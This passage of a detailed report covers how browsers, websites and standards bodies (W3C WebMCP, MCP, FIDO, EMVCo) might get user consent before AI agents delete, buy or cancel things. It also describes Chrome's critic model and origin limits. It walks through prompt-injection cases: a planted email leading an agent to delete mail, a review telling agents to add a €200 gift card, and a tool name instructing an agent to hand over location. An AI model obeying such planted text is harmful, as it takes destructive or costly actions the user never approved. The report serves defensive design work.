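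For the shoes, a cart mandate would fill the gap that SPC leaves. The user would approve a size 42 for €89, and the order for a size 24 would not match the signed record. With an intent mandate, the user would sign the limits beforehand and the agent could buy the shoes overnight. The shop or bank could reject a €389 pair, but not a €99 pair that the user finds ugly. Fahad Saleem of Mastercard, who explained the mandates to the Web Payments group, acknowledged that an agent could still make mistakes in carrying out the user's intent.

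McGruer said in November 2025 that nobody was proposing to let agents use passkeys or SPC to authenticate themselves as the user, but he saw a role for SPC where the user authenticates a mandate. Gerhard Oosthuizen of Entersekt, which sells authentication to banks, suggested extending SPC so that it could sign AP2's payment mandate.

Other participants doubted the mandates would be much use yet. Dan Pelegero, a payments consultant, asked how the work could proceed without a framework for settling disputes. A signed record of what the user wanted is little help if the card networks won't consider it when a customer demands a refund. Bradley warned in the W3C minutes that detailed intents were "potentially a privacy nightmare", because merchants could use them to track people. AP2 reduces how much data is shared by letting the final mandate carry hashes (short digital fingerprints) of earlier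 records. A bank can ask for the details later if it needs them.

Much of this work has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. In April 2026, it formed one group on authentication for agents and another on payments, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Google donated AP2, and Mastercard contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent. Proof of Talk's *Agentic commerce when the buyer is software* lists AP2 at version 0.2 and Verifiable Intent at draft 0.1, and notes that FIDO has given no completion date.

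EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has drafted a shared layer called Intent Services. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need for it with a user who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first few purchases stay within the limit, but the next could exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. Catching this requires a running total across shops, which a single shop can't keep.

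Payment companies are already supporting purchases by AI agents without waiting for these standards. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets a consumer authorise an agent to complete a purchase. Mastercard's *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* reports that the company has enabled all its European card issuers at the network level, with purchases taking place in "controlled, consent-based scenarios".

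### The Zurich workshop

The browser's role in payments by agents is still unsettled. In May 2026 HM (2026) complained to the Payment Request developers that their API was designed for a person clicking through a checkout and did not support agents that needed to pay for a service. Ian Jacobs of W3C, writing as ianbjacobs (2026), replied that the direction should become clearer after a workshop in September. According to W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026), di Manno told the group in July that agents were creating a growing need for a "trust surface", a place where users can rely on what they see. He suggested that the browser could build on SPC to provide one.

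W3C held the workshop, "E-commerce for Humans and AI Agents", in Zurich on 8 and 9 September with GS1, the organisation behind product barcodes. The programme, W3C's *Workshop* (2026), covered much more than consent. Many talks were about product data, on the grounds that an agent can't buy the right product if it can't identify it. Yoav Weiss of Shopify compared WebMCP with other ways for agents to shop and discussed gaps in delegation and attestation, which is proof of what software is acting. FIDO's payments group presented its work on evidence of intent. Claudia Caluori, from an Italian law firm, argued that the business that deploys an automated actor is liable for it.

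The talk closest to the question of browser consent was "The Last Reversible Moment" by Scott Lee of Meridian Verity Group. Lee placed the final check in the system that would carry out the action, just before it takes effect. That system should check whether the exact action is still acceptable, given the agent's current authority, the target and terms, and whether the user has withdrawn permission. The merchant or the bank could run this check for a purchase, and the mail service could run it before deleting an email.

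Participants also held one session on trusted surfaces and another on what would stop an agent from bypassing the protocols altogether. For card payments in Europe, the risk that the payment won't be approved is a fairly good deterrent, but an agent that clicks an ordinary delete button loses nothing by ignoring a protocol for deletions.

### Standard fields and someone to check them

Secure Payment Confirmation can hold a shop to the payment details the customer saw because an amount, a currency and a payee mean much the same thing everywhere. A browser can display them without interpreting the rest of the sale. The shop also sends the transaction details to the bank separately, and the bank can automatically compare the two records and refuse to pay if they differ.

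Deletions have no such common fields. A mail service might count messages, a file-storage service might count folders, and a photo service might delete an album but keep its pictures. Standards developers could perhaps agree on fields for the type of item, the number of items, and how long the user can restore them. The values would still come from the website, with no second record to compare them with, such as the one a bank holds for a payment.

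Deletions may need an outside checker less than payments do. The bank checks a payment partly because the shop might cheat, but an honest mail service could check deletions itself. It could hold a deletion request, send the browser a challenge containing the details, and delete the messages only after receiving the user's signature on what the browser had shown. An agent misled by a planted email could not get past that check.

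WebAuthn already provides the keys and signatures for this but lacks the display, which remains unsettled in the transaction-confirmation issue. In November 2025, Cappalli mentioned a smaller idea, a hint that would select the authentication window's wording from a fixed list when the user isn't simply signing in. "Confirm a deletion" could be one entry, although it would not show which messages would be deleted. As with site-drawn confirmations, the protection would exist only on websites that requested it.

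Sending an email looks more like a payment because it has a recipient, whose address a browser could show if the site supplied it. But the damage often comes from the text or the attachment. The receiving mail server can check where a message came from, but not whether the sender meant to write it.

Cancellations vary more. Cancelling a flight might involve a booking number, a fee and a refund, while cancelling a phone contract might involve a notice period and a final bill. The bank would see any refund, but it has no reason to ask whether the customer wanted to cancel. The company would have to confirm the cancellation itself, and it is less neutral than a bank. An airline may profit from a cancellation the user didn't want, and a company about to lose a subscriber has an incentive to make confirmation needlessly hard.

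## What counts as a destructive action, and who can tell

A browser that asks for consent before destructive actions needs a way to recognise them. A shop that uses the browser's payment interface tells the browser that a payment is about to happen, but the browser gets no such signal when an agent's click empties a folder or ends a phone contract. A standard would have to define destructive actions and specify whom the browser should trust to identify a click or tool call as one.

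### Five places to draw the line

The broadest category is a write, which is any action that changes stored information. Writes are fairly easy to identify, but a consent rule for all of them would cover most of what makes an agent useful, including adding items to a shopping cart. It would also miss some harms. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Victor Huang, 2025) describes a shopping tool that takes a dress size and a price, and a second version that also takes the user's age, location and whether she is pregnant. Both versions only fetch a list of dresses, but the second gives the shop private facts about the user.

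In the narrow sense, an action is destructive if it removes or overwrites something that already exists, so deleting a photo counts but uploading one does not. People often use the word more loosely to include purchases and sent messages, because these are also hard to undo.

An action is irreversible if the user can't restore the earlier state. This depends on the service, and often on how much time has passed. If a service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the user can restore one on the first day but not on the thirty-first. Many irreversible actions are also trivial, such as sending a read receipt, which few people would want to be prompted about.

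A consequential action is one with stakes high enough that the user would want to know about it first. This definition comes closest to the purpose of a consent rule, but applying it requires a judgement about the user's life that a browser is badly placed to make.

The last candidate is an action that other people will notice. Once a colleague has read a message, the sender can't make the colleague forget it.

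The table below applies these categories to nine tasks. The WebMCP group used the first four as examples when it debated the question in May 2026. All nine are writes, so the table has no read/write column.

| Action | Removes or overwrites something | Hard to reverse | Consequential | Noticeable by other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a new email draft | No | No | No | No |
| Send an email | No | Yes | Depends on the message | Yes |
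| Invite people to a calendar event | No | Partly: the user can cancel, but guests have seen it | Depends on the guests | Yes |
| Add an item to a cart | No | No | No | Usually not |
| Cancel a subscription | Yes | Depends on whether the company will restore the old terms | Usually | Only by the company |
| Change a password | Yes | Only for someone who doesn't know the new one | Yes | Usually not |
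| Publish a post | No | Partly: the author can delete it, but copies may remain | Depends on the post | Yes |
| Move an email to the bin | Yes, from the inbox | Not while it stays in the bin | Rarely | No |
| Delete an email for good | Yes | Yes | Depends on the email | No |

None of these columns would make a good rule by itself. The narrow sense of "destructive" excludes sending emails and publishing posts but includes moving a newsletter to the bin. A rule based on what other people notice would have missed the deletions in Anthropic's inbox test.

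"Consequential" gives the most sensible answers, but many of them depend on what the agent is sending or deleting. An agent can use the same `sendEmail` tool to send a thank-you note or a resignation letter, and the tool's single label has to cover both.

The same password-change function can have reversible or irreversible results for the user, depending on who chose the new password. Someone who changes a password and remembers the new one can change it again. But if an attacker has tricked the agent into setting a password that only the attacker knows, the user is locked out.

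### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

WebMCP's designers could look to a set of labels that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted in March 2025. In MCP, a program called a server provides tools, and the application that runs the agent is the client. The server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a post on the project's blog:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool doesn't change anything. The default is false.
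- `destructiveHint` means that the tool's changes may destroy something and not merely add to it. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint` means that a client can safely repeat a call with the same inputs. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside people or systems. The default is true.

An action can be safe to repeat and still be irreversible. For example, deleting a message a second time does no further damage, but the first deletion can't be undone.

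If a server's developer adds no hints, the client should default to caution and assume that the tool changes things, might destroy them and reaches the outside world. A client might use the hints to run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking the user, and to show a warning before running a destructive one.

In practice, many MCP servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Developers of autonomous agents tend to think confirmations get in the way and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, while large companies want more hints than MCP offers.

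`openWorldHint` has turned out to provide little information about online services. Outreach, which makes sales software, sets it to true for all its tools because they contact the company's own servers. StackOne, which connects agents to business applications, also sets it to true for every action.

A label on one tool can't capture a danger that comes from combining several. The Model Context Protocol post gives the example of `search_emails`, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent also reads text from strangers and can send messages, an instruction planted in that text could make it find and forward private emails. By March 2026, MCP contributors had proposed five additions to deal with gaps like this. A new interest group also planned to discuss whether software should set some labels when a tool is called. That could help with `sendEmail`, because by then the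 message exists and software can inspect it.

### How WebMCP got a "consequential" hint

W3C's minutes from December 2025 mention the WebMCP group's issue 53, a proposal by Khushal Sagar for hints about the side effects of tools. An early version of the draft, *WebMCP*, adopted only `readOnlyHint`. A shop could use it to distinguish searching from buying, but not buying from adding an item to the cart.

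Johann Hofmann of Google opened issue 176 to ask for a finer distinction. At the group's meeting on 14 May 2026, according to W3C's minutes, Hofmann favoured "reversible". He thought agents should be able to explore an interface and undo things, as people like to do. Drafting an email would count as reversible, but sending it would not. Hofmann wasn't sure how to classify a calendar invitation that goes to other people.

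Huang, of Microsoft, thought the invitation could be both consequential and destructive. Huang worried that developers might apply "consequential" too loosely, and traced MCP's "destructive" to the usual database operations of creating, reading, updating and deleting. One option was to adopt "destructive" along with something like MCP's open-world hint, though Huang considered MCP's own hint meaningless on the web because everything there is open. Hofmann suggested "noticeable by other people" instead, and doubted that the narrowest sense of "destructive" had enough uses. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla disagreed that everything on the web is open-world, citing adding to a shopping cart as a counterexample. VanderSloot also asked whether WebMCP should try to stay close to MCP.

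Dominic Farolino, also at Google, questioned whether any set of labels would fit every case. A site could put the warning in the tool's plain-language description, for example that the event may be with someone important. Farolino also proposed that a site could declare, when registering a tool, whether the tool will need the user, instead of leaving this hidden in the tool's code. VanderSloot liked a version in which `readOnlyHint` would imply that no interaction was needed. Huang objected that it would push developers towards one user experience.

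Hofmann replied to the idea of using descriptions by saying that the hint is "not meant for the model". Its purpose is to let other software restrict a model that it doesn't fully trust, for instance by hiding certain tools. A description can't do this reliably because a model has to interpret it first, whereas a browser can use a true-or-false value directly in a rule. The group didn't choose a label that day and decided to identify use cases first.

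W3C's minutes of 28 May record a decision to specify a "consequential" hint that is false by default. Hofmann and Farolino had concluded from discussing use cases that most tools, at a rough guess about 90%, are neither destructive nor consequential. Hofmann wanted the hint to mark points of high friction, since users would tire of the prompts if they had to approve every tool. VanderSloot again raised the possibility of matching MCP's hints, but Huang thought MCP's designers had given theirs little consideration. Participants agreed that they didn't yet have the data to confirm that "off by default" was right, and hoped that Chrome's public trial would supply it.

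In guidance for websites updated in September, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends `consequentialHint` for "high-stakes or non-reversible actions", such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* applies the hint to any action that is significant, real-world or non-reversible, including deletions. This definition is very wide because an action has to meet only one of the three criteria. Sending any email has an effect in the real world, so a careful developer could label every message tool consequential, much as Huang had feared.

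The default is a bigger problem for deletions, because WebMCP assumes that a tool with no hints may change something, but nothing very important. If the developer of a mail service forgets the label, `emptyBin` looks the same to the browser as `addToCart`. An MCP client would treat both as potentially destructive unless they were labelled otherwise. The guide also advises developers never to write `false`, because leaving a hint out means the same thing. As a result, the browser can't tell whether a developer left a hint out deliberately or never thought about it.

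With a default of true, users would face prompts for nine harmless tools for every one that needed a prompt, if the 90% estimate is about right and developers didn't label the harmless ones. The group chose the default that suits ordinary use, but a standard that aimed to stop every unapproved deletion would probably need a default of true.

### What a website can vouch for

The website is the natural source for the label, since its developers know what each button does. But WebMCP's own security notes say there is "no guarantee" that a tool's "declared intent matches its actual behavior". Tom Jones quoted that sentence in a W3C security discussion in November 2025. He worried that an agent could run up charges on a user's credit card, and called for a separate layer to test results against intent. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* notes that WebKit later cited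 the same sentence when it objected to WebMCP.

The mismatch can be accidental. Huang's slides give the example of a shop with a tool called `finalizeCart`. A user asks the agent to show the cart, and the agent calls the tool, which buys everything in it. The shop can blame the agent for misunderstanding, and the agent's maker can blame the shop for a vague name. Huang noted that this wasn't really a security concern, but it is a serious concern for consent, because a browser that relied on the shop's labels would have no reason to interrupt if the shop had also left off the hint.

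MCP's designers argued about the same weakness. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol describes the compromise, which was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much to trust it. In practice, most clients trust a server because the user installed it. Browsers have no equivalent step, because people open unfamiliar websites all day.

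A dishonest mail service gains nothing by tricking an agent into deleting users' messages, because it can delete them itself. A more likely problem is a site that doesn't want its users interrupted. A shop, for example, has a reason not to mark its checkout tool as consequential, because doing so can trigger a confirmation prompt, and some customers will change their minds when they see it.

A browser could respond by trusting only the labels that call for more caution. If a site marks a tool as consequential, the browser can ask the user for consent even if it doesn't trust the site, since the worst result is an unnecessary question. Trusting a read-only label, however, means skipping a check. Google offers developers an example agent that always trusts the labels, which Chrome for Developers (2026) describes as a way to see how they change an agent's behaviour. That is reasonable for developers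 testing their own sites, but a browser that trusted every site's labels would let any site switch off the safeguard.

### What a browser can see for itself

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, already separates reading from writing. Every request has a method. GET, which retrieves a page, is a "safe" method, meaning that the browser isn't asking the server to change anything. POST, PUT and DELETE are unsafe. The HTTP standard recommends that browsers make users aware of an unsafe action before they request it, which is close to what supporters of browser consent want for agents.

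Many websites ignored the distinction and put deletions behind ordinary links, which send GET requests. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the links on a page in advance so that they would open faster. On some sites those links included "delete", and people lost data without clicking anything. JavaScript confirmations didn't help, because the program fetched the address without running the code attached to the click.

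The HTTP method can also make a harmless action look destructive. An ordinary HTML form can send only GET or POST, and many applications use POST for searches as well as for orders. A browser that asked before every POST request would constantly interrupt people and still miss deletions triggered by GET links. StackOne calls the method "a poor proxy" for whether an action is safe to repeat, particularly when one action involves several steps. StackOne instead relies on effects that a developer has declared, such as "read" or "delete", which again requires trusting the developer.

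The distinction has still been useful. Browsers rely on it when they warn people before sending the same form twice. Sites also had a reason to fix their links once other software acted on the rule and damaged their users' data. A shop that omits `consequentialHint` has no similar reason to add it, because omitting it means fewer interrupted sales.

With actuation, the browser can look at the page as well as the request, but the page's code often gives few clues about what an action will do. The small open-source agent aidaemon scans the selector, the code that identifies a button, for telltale words. Its developers expect the scan to miss a lot, since real selectors tend to look like `#btn-3` or `.checkout-cta`. The agent treats any type of action it doesn't recognise as one that changes something.

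### What a model can guess

A language model can use more of the context, including the words on the button, the warning beside it and the user's original request, and it can recognize that a message is a resignation letter. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that agent developers use a second model, called a critic, to check each tool call before it runs. The critic compares the user's request with the function's name and inputs. It usually doesn't see the web content that may have tricked the first model.

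A critic can check whether the user wanted an action without deciding whether the action is destructive, which avoids some of the trouble with definitions. Calling `deleteMessages` clearly doesn't match a request to summarize the inbox. But it does fit a request to tidy the inbox, and the critic would then need information about which messages matter and whether the service keeps copies. The critic could also misinterpret a name like `finalizeCart` as easily as the agent did.

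Google classes critics as probabilistic safeguards. It recommends that agents also assume, as a fixed rule, that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. Google gives no error rates for critics in the guidance and tells developers to measure how well their own defences work.

Those error rates would matter a great deal because consequential actions are rare. If an agent made 1,000 tool calls, 100 of them consequential, a model that classified 95% of each kind correctly would miss five consequential actions and raise 45 unnecessary prompts alongside 95 useful ones. But an agent may search and read dozens of times before it buys or deletes anything, so the share of consequential calls is probably lower than the share of consequential tools. If only ten of the 1,000 calls were consequential, the same model would still raise about 50 unnecessary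 prompts but only nine or ten useful ones.

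## The consent request proposed for WebMCP

In 2025, Khushal Sagar of Google opened issue 44, "Managing action specific permissions", on the public tracker of the group developing WebMCP. The issue concerns actions, such as deletions, that would probably always need some form of consent from the user. The group has since worked on two versions of a request for consent that a website can make to the user. It has not agreed on a rule that would require the browser to ask when the website doesn't.

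### Why the group wanted a threat model first

At W3C's annual meeting in November 2025, the group resolved that it needed a threat model to judge what role browser-mediated consent should play in tool calls. The agenda for the group's December meeting listed this task under issue 44.

It makes sense to start there, because the description of the action in a prompt should come from someone other than the likely attacker. In Anthropic's inbox test, a stranger's email misled the agent but the mail service was honest, so the service could have accurately told the user what was about to happen. If the website is the attacker, its description of the action can't be trusted. If the agent has simply misunderstood the user, almost any clear question would help.

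The day before the resolution, Huang had asked the group to assume that an agent acts with the user's identity, may know the user's browsing history and payment details, and can use information from several websites at once. The slides also covered possible attacks through a website's tools, such as a weather tool whose name contains an instruction to hand over the user's location. A consent prompt for WebMCP therefore can't rely on the website being honest.

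The threat model took a long time to write. In December Huang thought the group had identified 70 to 80% of the threats. The following May, according to W3C's minutes, Dominic Farolino said the model existed "in our heads", and Johann Hofmann confirmed that there was no draft yet. W3C's security groups held two sessions on WebMCP in July, and according to the minutes of 20 August, Simone Onofri had recently shared a draft. By then Chrome's public trial was under way, and the group had redesigned its consent request once.

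### A permission for individual tools

When the group returned to issue 44 in December 2025, Huang described a prompt that the browser would show at a website's request. According to W3C's minutes, it would look like an ordinary browser permission but could be more granular, depending on how many tools the site wanted the agent to use and which ones. For example, if a streaming service offered tools for changing a plan, updating a payment card and cancelling, the user could allow the agent to change the plan but not to cancel.

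The obstacle Huang saw was that pages register their tools at runtime, and the browser can't check them beforehand. A stored permission would make this worse, because the service could keep the name `changePlan` and replace the code behind it. The user's earlier consent would then cover a function that didn't exist when they gave it.

Hofmann thought the group could require consent in the draft "with MUSTs". In a web standard, "MUST" in capitals marks something software has to do to conform. Hofmann did not think web specifications ever dictated a specific interface, though, so each browser maker would design its own prompt, as it does for camera access.

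It is less clear who would have to ask. Hofmann spoke of WebMCP-conforming agents asking permission before they act, which would put the duty on the agent. Who has the duty matters little when one company makes both the browser and the agent. But an agent can also run in another company's browser extension, and Brandon Walderman of Microsoft worried that an extension might skip the consent checks. A "MUST" addressed to the browser would protect the user more, because the browser could refuse to run the tool until the user answered. The group made no decision on issue 44 at that meeting.

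### Cancelling a subscription with requestUserInteraction()

By early 2026, WebMCP's developers had added a way for tools to ask the user. In the updated proposal by Walderman and colleagues, a tool can call a method named `requestUserInteraction()` while it is running. A streaming service could write its cancellation tool like this:

```js
async function cancelSubscription({ plan }, agent) {
  const agreed = await agent.requestUserInteraction(
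    () => showCancelDialog(plan));
  if (!agreed) throw new Error("The user kept the plan.");
  return endPlan(plan);
}
```

Suppose that a user has asked an agent to reduce their monthly spending, and the agent decides to cancel their Premium plan. The call goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the browser to call `cancelSubscription` for the Premium plan.
2. The browser runs the service's function. It passes in the name of the plan and an object that represents the agent for the length of the call.
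3. The function calls `requestUserInteraction()` and supplies the code for a dialog. It then waits for an answer.
4. The service's code draws the dialog, which might warn that the user will lose their saved films at the end of the month.
5. The user clicks "Keep my plan" or "Cancel my plan", and the answer goes back to the service's function.
6. If the user wants to keep the plan, the function stops with an error. Otherwise, it tells the service's server to end the plan.
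7. The agent receives the result.

Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps*, listed `requestUserInteraction()` among the additions since August 2025 and described it as a way for tools to ask the browser to get the user's confirmation. Walderman explained in May, however, that the page is responsible for presenting the dialog, collecting the answer and acting on it. The agent does not need to know that the page asked. Chromestatus also describes WebMCP's interactions as taking place through "app-controlled UI". The website therefore makes the request through a browser interface but draws the confirmation itself.

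The browser could still have helped at the third step, for example by bringing the tab to the front or stopping the agent from clicking "Cancel my plan" itself. But the draft never defined what the browser should do. It named the method and included only a note to fill in the steps later.

A more serious limitation is that a tool doesn't have to call the method. If the streaming service's developer leaves out the request and the line that checks the answer, `cancelSubscription` is still a valid tool, and it ends the plan as soon as the agent calls it. In the draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group, the steps for running a JavaScript tool "simply invoke" the function the page supplied and include no step where the browser asks the user.

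Google Chrome Labs' booking demonstration, *WebMCP*, contains a tool of this kind. When an agent calls `bookSlot`, the function sends the booking straight to the server. It receives an object that would let it ask the user, but doesn't use it. The same page tells developers that the user is still in the loop "for permission and confirmation". That may be true if the agent or the browser asks first, but the tool doesn't ensure that either does.

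### When the user is not looking at the page

A dialog on a page is useful only if someone can see the page. In issue 165, Alex Nahas asked what should happen when the user is present but controls the browser remotely. This had become a practical question because Cloudflare was experimentally supporting WebMCP in Browser Run, a service that runs Chrome without a visible window. A user might give instructions through a chat app on a phone while the website opened its dialog in a browser on a server. Cloudflare's workaround is a frame that lets the user operate the remote page, but Nahas wanted a method that a program could use.

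At the May 2026 meeting, Walderman suggested starting from elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server request information from the user through the client. The server needs the client for this because it usually has no window of its own. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2025), a server sends the message "Please provide your GitHub username". It can also send a schema for the expected answer, which the client can use to build a form and check the user's input. MCP leaves out complicated form structures so that clients can keep the experience simple.

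The group resolved to design something similar, and in June Walderman proposed a change to the draft in pull request 204, *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026). The new method, `requestUserInput()`, would have three modes. The table shows how the streaming service could use each one for a cancellation.

| Mode | What the service does | Who displays the question | Suits a browser on a remote server |
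|---|---|---|---|
| `interactive` | Opens a dialog on its page, as before | The website | No |
| `form` | Sends a question and a schema for the answer | The agent's software | Yes |
| `url` | Sends a link to a confirmation page | The website that the link leads to | Yes |

The `form` mode would come closest to browser-mediated consent when the agent is part of the browser, because the browser maker's software would display the question. W3C's minutes of 11 June record that Farolino had originally preferred it because it kept the interaction in the browser, but had grown more sceptical by the meeting. MCP tools need such forms because they don't have HTML, whereas a website can already show a form on its page. Farolino also thought that having to know whether the user was local or remote would make websites more complicated. Walderman had heard similar criticism from others, who pointed out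 that agents have their own ways of asking users for information.

The `url` mode lets the user give information directly to the website through a link. Nahas explained that MCP uses elicitation partly for security, so that users can supply passwords and other credentials without putting them into the agent's context. Walderman added that a form can keep an answer away from the language model, but not from the rest of the agent's software.

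A link could also help with cancellations, even though they involve no password. If the user opens the confirmation page on their own phone and the agent is running on a server, the agent can't press the button for them. Farolino saw value in having the user visit something outside the space where the agent operates. To get the link to the user, Walderman suggested that the browser could open it locally or forward it to the remote agent's app, depending on where the user was. But, as Farolino pointed out, the browser can't always detect that an agent is controlling it. It may therefore fail to forward the link when it needs to.

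On 11 June, the group agreed to specify the `interactive` mode first and keep discussing the other two. Chrome's developers were most interested in this mode. It does what `requestUserInteraction()` was meant to do, so remote users, whose needs prompted the redesign, still have no way to answer a consent request.

The group has been slow to put even this into the draft. Walderman's pull request defined the new method's inputs and outputs but left its steps for later, and Farolino didn't want to fill the draft with empty methods. Another contributor suggested removing the old interface until the group had a proper replacement, and Farolino prepared pull request 205 to do that. The group's minutes for 25 June and 20 August mention neither method. On 1 September, Chrome for Developers described consent management as under discussion and still told website developers that the draft included `requestUserInteraction()`.

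### Problems with a request that websites control

Suppose the agent asks in its own side panel whether to cancel Premium, and the user says yes. The streaming service then opens its dialog and asks again. By December 2025, the participants in issue 44 had discussed how to avoid this double prompting, but neither side can easily drop its question. The agent receives only the tool's result, so it can't tell whether the service will ask. The service has no information about what the agent has already asked, and may not be able to identify the agent. In August 2026, Yoav Weiss of Shopify said that developers wanted to know which agents their users had, but he doubted that browsers could tell them in enough detail.

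Participants have suggested ways to coordinate the two. Farolino suggested declaring in advance that a tool will involve the user, so that an agent could leave it to the website to ask for confirmation. Hofmann suggested making information available while the tool runs, so that the website could decide whether to ask.

Both ideas require one party to rely on the other's prompt. If the service relies on the agent's, the user loses a check on an agent that may have misunderstood them. If the agent relies on the service's, a company that wants to keep a subscriber writes the only prompt. A prompt from the browser would avoid both problems, provided the browser could also notify the service that the user had approved the call. The service might still want its own confirmation for a large contract, since it would have to rely on the browser's report without the signature that a bank gets from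 Secure Payment Confirmation.

Much of the text in a browser's prompt for a tool call would also come from the website. According to the December minutes, malicious sites could exploit their own text when it appears in a privileged part of the browser, which pages normally can't control. A dishonest service could give the name "Keep my free trial" to a tool that starts a yearly contract. Users might trust that name more in the browser's own window than on the service's page.

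The browser should probably show a fixed sentence of its own, such as "This site is about to make a change that may be hard to undo," and put the tool's name below it, clearly marked as the website's wording. With the fixed sentence alone, the user couldn't tell a cancellation from an upgrade. The website could still give the tool a false name, but the user could see that the name came from the website.

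Websites could also ask too often. The proposal by Walderman and colleagues lets a tool call `requestUserInteraction()` several times in one run and sets no limit. The streaming service could respond to a cancellation with a discount offer, then a survey, then another offer, while the agent waits. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla wanted a guarantee that users would see any request made during a tool call, but warned that an abusive site "could be hammering away" at them. A browser that suppresses excessive requests can't guarantee that users will see every one.

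Browsers limit some requests by requiring a recent click on the page. That works badly here, because the user's last click may have been in the agent's panel several minutes earlier. Walderman reported that Sagar also worried about malicious pages demanding attention and thought a more structured request would help. In the `form` mode, the software that displays the request receives a question and the permitted answers, so it can limit their length and number. In the `interactive` mode, the page supplies code, and the browser can't easily distinguish a confirmation from an advertisement. The group is starting with `interactive`, which postpones the mode that would make such abuse easier to control.

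Huang objected that the group might push website developers to ask users for consent at all. In Huang's view, a user may already have made the decision with the agent, and encouraging developers to call `requestUserInteraction()` would force a specific user experience on them. A mail service might prefer to delete a message immediately and offer an "Undo" button, while a bank might prefer to ask in its own app.

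Hofmann's principle that standards shouldn't dictate an interface only partly answers this. Browser makers could design their own prompts, but a website would still have to accept an interruption it hadn't chosen. Website developers and small agent developers would have less to build, though, if the browser asked for consent. Hofmann wanted agents without the resources of a large technology company to be able to comply with WebMCP, and that would be easier if their developers didn't each have to build a reliable consent prompt.

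### What a platform rule would have to add

Even if `requestUserInput()` were finished, it would help only on websites that chose to use it. A platform rule would have to change the steps for running a tool so that the browser first decides whether the call needs consent and, if it does, waits for the user's answer before running any of the page's code for that tool. The rule would cover only tool calls, so it would not apply when an agent clicks the page's own "Cancel" button.

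The browser would need a way to decide which calls to hold for confirmation. Currently, the browser may ask for confirmation when a website sets `consequentialHint`, and a platform rule could require it to ask. The rule would also have to set a default for tools without the hint.

The rule would then need to specify the minimum that the prompt must show, even if browser makers designed the rest. For the cancellation, the prompt could show the service's address, the names of the agent and the tool, and the plan that the agent has selected. The browser can guarantee that it will pass exactly those values to the service's function, but not that the function will cancel only that plan.

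Approval should cover a single call with those values. If the agent switches from the Premium plan to the Family plan, the browser should ask again. The tool also has to stay the same while the user is deciding, because otherwise a page could show the user one tool and run another. In June 2026 the group agreed to sketch a way for pages to update the parts of a tool that the model can't see, such as the function behind it. Farolino didn't want tools to change while they were running, and a consent rule would have to also block changes while the prompt is open.

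An agent might treat a user's refusal as a temporary failure and call the tool again, so the browser should be able to reject the same call for the rest of the task without asking the user again. It should also report the refusal clearly enough that the agent doesn't mistake it for a technical fault.

Remote browsers would be the hardest case. If nobody can see the browser's prompt, the safe rule is to refuse the call unless the browser can reach the user through a channel the agent can't use to answer. That would require something like the `url` mode, with the browser sending the request instead of the website. The rule would also stop some legitimate automation, such as a streaming company's overnight test of its own cancellation tool. The standard could allow an exception for test accounts, but the browser would have to trust someone's claim that an account was a test account.

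## What agentic browsers already ask users to confirm

With no standard in place, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own rules for when a browser agent must stop and ask the user. As a result, one product may ask the user to confirm a request to delete some emails, while another may refuse it.

### How Chrome checks its agent

Chrome's agent is Google's Gemini model, and Google calls the feature "auto browse". According to 9to5Google (2026), the model runs in the cloud but acts in the browser on the user's computer, so it can use sites where the user is already signed in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the safeguards. Google assumes that the main model, called the planner, is vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads web pages. Other parts of the system therefore check the planner's proposed actions without reading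 those pages.

The User Alignment Critic is a second Gemini model that serves the same purpose as the critics Google recommends to other agent developers. It can veto any action the planner proposes. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and makes a new plan, and can return control to the user if it keeps failing. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so its input might show that the agent is about to click "Confirm" on a mail site but omit the warning beside the button.

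Chrome also limits the origins that the agent can use during a task. The agent may only read some origins, but may also click and type on others. If a user asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, for example, the recipe site could be read-only while the grocery shop allows clicking and typing. A gating function, which is also shielded from web content, decides whether an origin is relevant to the task. Chrome can then withhold content from all other origins from the model, including frames from unrelated advertisers.

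Chrome began with a simpler version that tracked a single set of origins for both reading and acting. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) described the critic and the origin limits as pillars of Chrome's security in August, but did not specify whether Chrome now keeps separate sets for reading and acting.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before its agent opens certain banking or medical sites, which it identifies from a fixed list. It also asks before Google Password Manager signs in to a site, and the model never gets the password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before it makes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential action, and will then either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. Google uses both fixed rules and models to trigger these confirmations, but Parker does not disclose which actions rely on rules and which on models.

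Google's current help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, has a longer list. Gemini may hand the task back to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it starts a task, sends a communication, changes the user's data, submits a form or schedules an event.

### Buying a T-shirt in Chrome

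Suppose a user asks Gemini to buy a plain black T-shirt for less than €25 from a particular shop. Somebody has planted an instruction in a customer review there, telling agents to add a €200 gift card to the order. Chrome's safeguards should work as follows:

1. Gemini shows the user its plan and waits until the user clicks "Start Task".
2. The gating function accepts the shop as relevant, so Chrome lets the agent read and click there.
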